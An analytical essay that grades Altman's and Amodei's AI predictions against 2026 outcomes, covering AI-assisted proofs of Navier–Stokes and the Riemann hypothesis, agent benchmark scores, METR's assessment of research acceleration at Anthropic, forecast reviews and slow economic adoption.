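By December 2026, some of the dates in the leaders' essays had arrived. Scoring the predictions takes judgment, because Altman and Amodei seldom said what would count as success. The fairest method is to turn each claim into a test that stays close to its author's words before looking at the result.

### Altman's three milestones

In June 2025, Altman wrote that agents that can do real cognitive work had arrived that year. A reasonable test is whether AI could finish an hour or more of skilled work with little supervision by the end of 2025, and it could, at least in programming. But Altman deserves little credit for foresight, since he was describing something he thought had already happened.

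For 2026 he predicted systems that can "figure out novel insights". This prediction should count as correct only if an AI finds something that specialists didn't know and consider important, and at least one of the main ideas is the AI's own. Mathematics offers the clearest cases because a computer can check a proof.

On September 5, an internal OpenAI system solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. OpenAI announced the result three days later. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the question of whether smooth three-dimensional motion can break down had been open for roughly 90 years. The system proved that it can break down. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize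 problem* (2026) describes a smooth force acting on a fluid at rest and a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, its core shrinking and spinning faster until the equations fail. OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

How independently the system worked is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on closely related problems, using AI tools from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Buckmaster says OpenAI first prompted its agents only after hearing about the pair's progress, in an account quoted at length in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it became public, but it can't rule out that anonymized data from their sessions helped improve its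 models. The dispute matters more for who deserves credit than for Altman's prediction, because both teams relied heavily on AI.

The second case is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that tightly limits how far the number of primes can differ from the standard estimate. On November 20, Alpöge released a proof made with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent programs had accepted the proof. Two of those programs have been formally proved to be unable to accept a false proof.

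According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search himself and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. That passes the test, though it is evidence of a superb collaborator more than of an AI working alone. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of work with Claude and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Altman's second milestone was therefore clearly met on time.

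His prediction that robots "may" come in 2027 is still open. Setting a test now would help, before anyone has a result to defend. One possible test is whether, by the end of 2027, a robot is on sale that can do many different jobs in ordinary homes or workplaces without remote human control.

### Is powerful AI here?

Amodei wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026". On the strictest reading, that would require one system to have all six properties he listed by the end of 2026.

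| Property | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Smarter than Nobel winners in most fields | Surpasses leading experts at proofs, and also at work that calls for judgment or taste | Partly met |
| Uses a computer more skillfully than the best people | Does nearly all remote jobs at least as well as a professional | Unmet |
| Works alone for hours, days or weeks | Finishes most tasks of that length | Partly met |
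| Operates existing equipment through a computer | Can send commands to machines that accept them | Probably met |
| Runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Reaches both numbers with the strongest model | Partly met |
| Copies work separately or together | Thousands of copies solve one hard problem jointly | Met |

The proofs more than meet Amodei's criterion of proving unsolved theorems, but his standard also covers "most relevant fields", and models still do poorly on some tasks that call for judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes METR's results on such tasks. In one, models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers, but the staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time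 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

These are only two tasks, and the staff may prefer tests that resemble their own. But such a gap is reasonable to expect. Developers can train a model by rewarding it whenever a computer confirms that a proof or program works. They have no equally quick way to confirm that a research direction was wise or that a novel, another of Amodei's examples, is extremely good.

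The best measure of how well AI does remote work is the Remote Labor Index, the share of real freelance projects that an AI agent completes at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. That is a large improvement in 13 months, but the agent still falls short on nearly six projects in ten, and Amodei's standard is the most capable people in the world, which is well above an ordinary professional.

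The odds of success on the index went from about 1 in 39 against to 0.7 to 1, a 27-fold rise. If they rose by the same factor again over the next 13 months, the score would reach

(0.70 × 27) / (1 + 0.70 × 27) ≈ 95%

This is only an extrapolation, because the remaining projects may be harder for reasons that more training won't fix. But it shows why a score of 41% is compatible with powerful AI arriving fairly soon.

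For long tasks, the most useful figures are in OpenAI's November report on its own researchers, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes:

| Time a person would need | Agents' success in March 2026 | In October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents therefore fail to finish most such tasks by themselves. If a week of work consisted of five day-long tasks, each with a 35% chance of success, an agent would complete all five about once in 200 attempts. The kind of work matters too. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

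These figures somewhat understate what the agents can do, because OpenAI counted only tasks they finished without human help, while Amodei's definition allows an AI to ask for clarification, as a good employee would. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, perhaps giving agents harder work as the agents improved. The Navier–Stokes agents worked for 88 hours to solve a problem that people had failed to solve for decades. AI can sometimes do very long tasks alone, but it can't yet do them reliably.

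That effort also gives a rough measure of speed. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, and at most 10,000 of them worked at once, so each averaged at least

130 billion / (10,000 × 88 × 3,600) ≈ 41 tokens a second

A person talking at 150 words a minute produces the equivalent of about three tokens a second. Each agent therefore wrote at least 12 times as fast as that, which is near the bottom of Amodei's range, though writing speed is an imperfect measure of thinking speed.

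Ten thousand copies is 1% of a million. Companies probably run more than a million copies of their everyday models, since a billion people each using one for two minutes a day would keep 1.4 million copies busy on average. It is unclear whether a lab could run that many copies of its strongest model. The prediction about cooperation is easier to judge, because the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on one proof.

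The property about equipment is easy to meet as Amodei worded it, because an agent that can use a computer can send instructions to any laboratory machine with a software interface. Doing useful experiments that way is much harder, partly because today's robots are clumsy.

Powerful AI has not arrived, and with less than a month of 2026 left, it is unlikely to arrive this year. Amodei gave 2026 only as the earliest date, so this doesn't refute him, but anyone who treated it as the expected date was wrong.

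### Forecasts about the labs' own research

In the fall of 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. In its September 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, the company says it met this goal. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

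OpenAI has met the goal by that definition, but it wrote the definition, took the measurements and announced the result itself. The word "can" also makes the test easier to pass, given the success rates OpenAI published two months later. A human intern who finished a third of day-long tasks without help would still be useful, so the claim is reasonable. The next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is much more demanding, because people at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

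METR, an outside organization given unusual access to Anthropic, tested Amodei's claim in January that AI was "substantially accelerating" the company's work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's main conclusion that AI capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration.

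This supports Amodei, since even the low end of the range is a real speed-up. But readers can't check the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR also writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Amodei's stronger prediction, that AI may build its successor by itself within one to two years, runs until January 2028.

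### Claims that came too early

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 well-known predictions. Five had come due by mid-August, and four of those had failed, including three made by the heads of AI companies.

Amodei correctly predicted that AI would write a growing share of code, but he expected it to happen much too soon. In March 2025, he said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI was not writing 90% of new code by September 2025. Even at Anthropic, which probably uses AI for programming as heavily as any company, the share was a little over 80% in May 2026, eight months later.

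Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Some software companies could say this had happened. But AI was helping with only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of the year, so it is hard to call the change material for companies in general. Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 was more clearly wrong.

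The ledger's 20% success rate isn't a fair measure of AI forecasts as a whole, because the site picks what it calls the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be the boldest, and uses AI models to check its verdicts. The fourth prediction it counts as a failure is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 statement that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. The site grades this by the number of American radiologists, which rose 17% between 2014 and 2023. That increase refutes the advice about training, but employment figures can't show whether a computer reads scans better than a doctor.

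How well Altman comes out depends on whether one counts his hedges. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the average of

(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Altman gave no percentages, so suppose that an unhedged claim means 95%, "likely" means 75% and "may" means 40%:

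| Altman's claim | Assumed probability | Happened? | Error with his hedge | Error if he had been certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that do cognitive work, 2025 | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Novel insights, 2026 | 75% | Yes | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Agents change companies' output, 2025 | 40% | No | 0.16 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.075 | 0.33 |

Altman did well when his hedges are taken into account, but a reader who ignored them and took all three claims as certain would have done worse than by tossing a coin. Three predictions are far too few to establish anyone's skill. Headlines about AI usually drop the hedges, however, and that alone could explain some of the leaders' reputation for hype.

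### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

The broadest comparison so far is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* by the writer Benjamin Todd (2026). He compared forecasts from several groups with what had happened by October 2026. Some came from a panel in which AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) answer the same questions. He also used a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the scenario *AI 2027*, and his own predictions.

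| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI finishes 80% of the time, on METR's measure | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
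| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem on the level of a Millennium problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever the leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

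Amodei's claim about code fits Todd's rule fairly well. Extending his six-month deadline to 18 months moves it to September 2026, and Anthropic had passed 80% by May. The rule turns his January forecast of powerful AI in one to two years into a range from early 2027 to early 2032. But Todd derived the rule from short forecasts, and longer ones could slip by more or less.

Todd says the errors arose because AI progress sped up in 2024 and nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Many forecasters, including him, predicted a pace between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He adds that he misread low scores. When a model's progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

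The review is limited partly because the misses it counts aren't independent. A single surprise about the pace of progress could have caused nearly all of them. A forecaster who underestimated progress on five related questions has made something closer to one mistake than five. Progress could next turn out slower than expected, and the same people would then look too optimistic.

Most of the questions also concern test scores and revenue, which are easy to measure and are what the labs work hardest to raise. Questions about METR's tasks that call for judgment might have made the cautious forecasters look better. Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he reports his own errors prominently, including the 7% chance he gave AI of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He also says his forecast of $225 billion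 in revenue for the frontier labs by the end of this year may prove too high.

Even the rare successful predictions were hard to tell from hype at the time. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who expected the breakthroughs in mathematics. When he said so in July 2025, Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

### Why the economy has changed so little

On one point the cautious forecasters were right. Todd and most others expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. The figures for 2026 show AI spreading through workplaces at an ordinary pace:

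- About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%.
- In the third quarter, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily, as Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026).
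- In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, no more than before.

The McKinsey share and the much lower Census figure measure different groups of businesses. The Census Bureau covers businesses of all kinds, most of them small, while McKinsey's respondents come disproportionately from large companies. The lack of growth is more informative than the level, because the models improved greatly over the same period.

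When GPT-4 came out in 2023, Sam Altman expected it to upend the software industry quickly. On August 23, 2026, he admitted to the podcaster David Senra that he had misjudged the speed because the economy has a great deal of inertia, with people still buying from the same companies and working in the ways they know. He was partly glad, since a slower transition should also be smoother. The interview is titled *Sam Altman on Building OpenAI & Betting on the Impossible*. Huxiu's *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026), whose title means "We overestimated how fast AI would change the world", gives the conversation in Chinese.

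His best example was his own work, which he still does much as he did 20 years ago, even though he has Codex, his company's agent. He clicks through his email, copies text between chat apps and works down a to-do list. He blamed this mainly on the product. In his view, AI is where smartphones were in the early 2000s, when most of the necessary technology existed but the iPhone did not.

The admission contradicts Altman's prediction in *The Gentle Singularity* that people would "assimilate new tools quickly". It also weakens his forecasts of rapid abundance, though not his forecasts about what AI will be able to do.

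Habit may not be the whole explanation, because unreliable agents save less work than their abilities suggest. Suppose that checking a finished job takes a fifth as long as doing it, and that a person has to redo every job the agent gets wrong. With a success rate of *p*, the person still spends

0.2 + (1 − *p*)

of the original time. At 41%, that is 79%, so the agent saves about a fifth of the work before anyone has paid for it. At 90%, the person spends only 30% of the original time. If this is roughly right, use could spread slowly for years and then quickly once agents become reliable, without any change in people's habits. It would also mean that the slow adoption of 2026 is only weak evidence against large effects later.

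For now, AI companies' revenue is better evidence of demand than of abundance. Two companies together bring in $100 billion a year, which is remarkable for such young companies but less than 0.1% of the world economy.

### Predictions that nobody can test yet

Most of the claims about abundance have dates that lie well ahead, or no fixed dates at all:

| Claim | When it can be tested |
|---|---|
| AI eliminates half of entry-level office jobs (Amodei, 2025) | 2026 to 2030 |
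| Superintelligence in "a few thousand days" (Altman) | Roughly 2030 to 2038, with no date at which it fails |
| Intelligence and energy become "wildly abundant" (Altman) | During the 2030s |
| Anyone can command as much intellectual capacity as everyone had in 2025 (Altman) | 2035 |
| 50 to 100 years of progress in biology (Amodei) | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives |

The jobs forecast has the nearest deadline. The earliest date in its range has passed without a visible collapse in employment, and the latest is more than three years away.

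Amodei's medical predictions are due five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, which hasn't happened yet. If it arrives at the end of 2027, they come due between the end of 2032 and the end of 2037. This moving deadline protects the predictions from unfair criticism, but it also means they can be postponed every year without ever failing.

Altman's claims about cheap goods can be tested earlier, because he says the savings depend on robots that build more robots. If no general-purpose robots are at work by the end of 2028, a year after his tentative date, very cheap houses in the 2030s will look much less likely, even if AI has proved many theorems by then.
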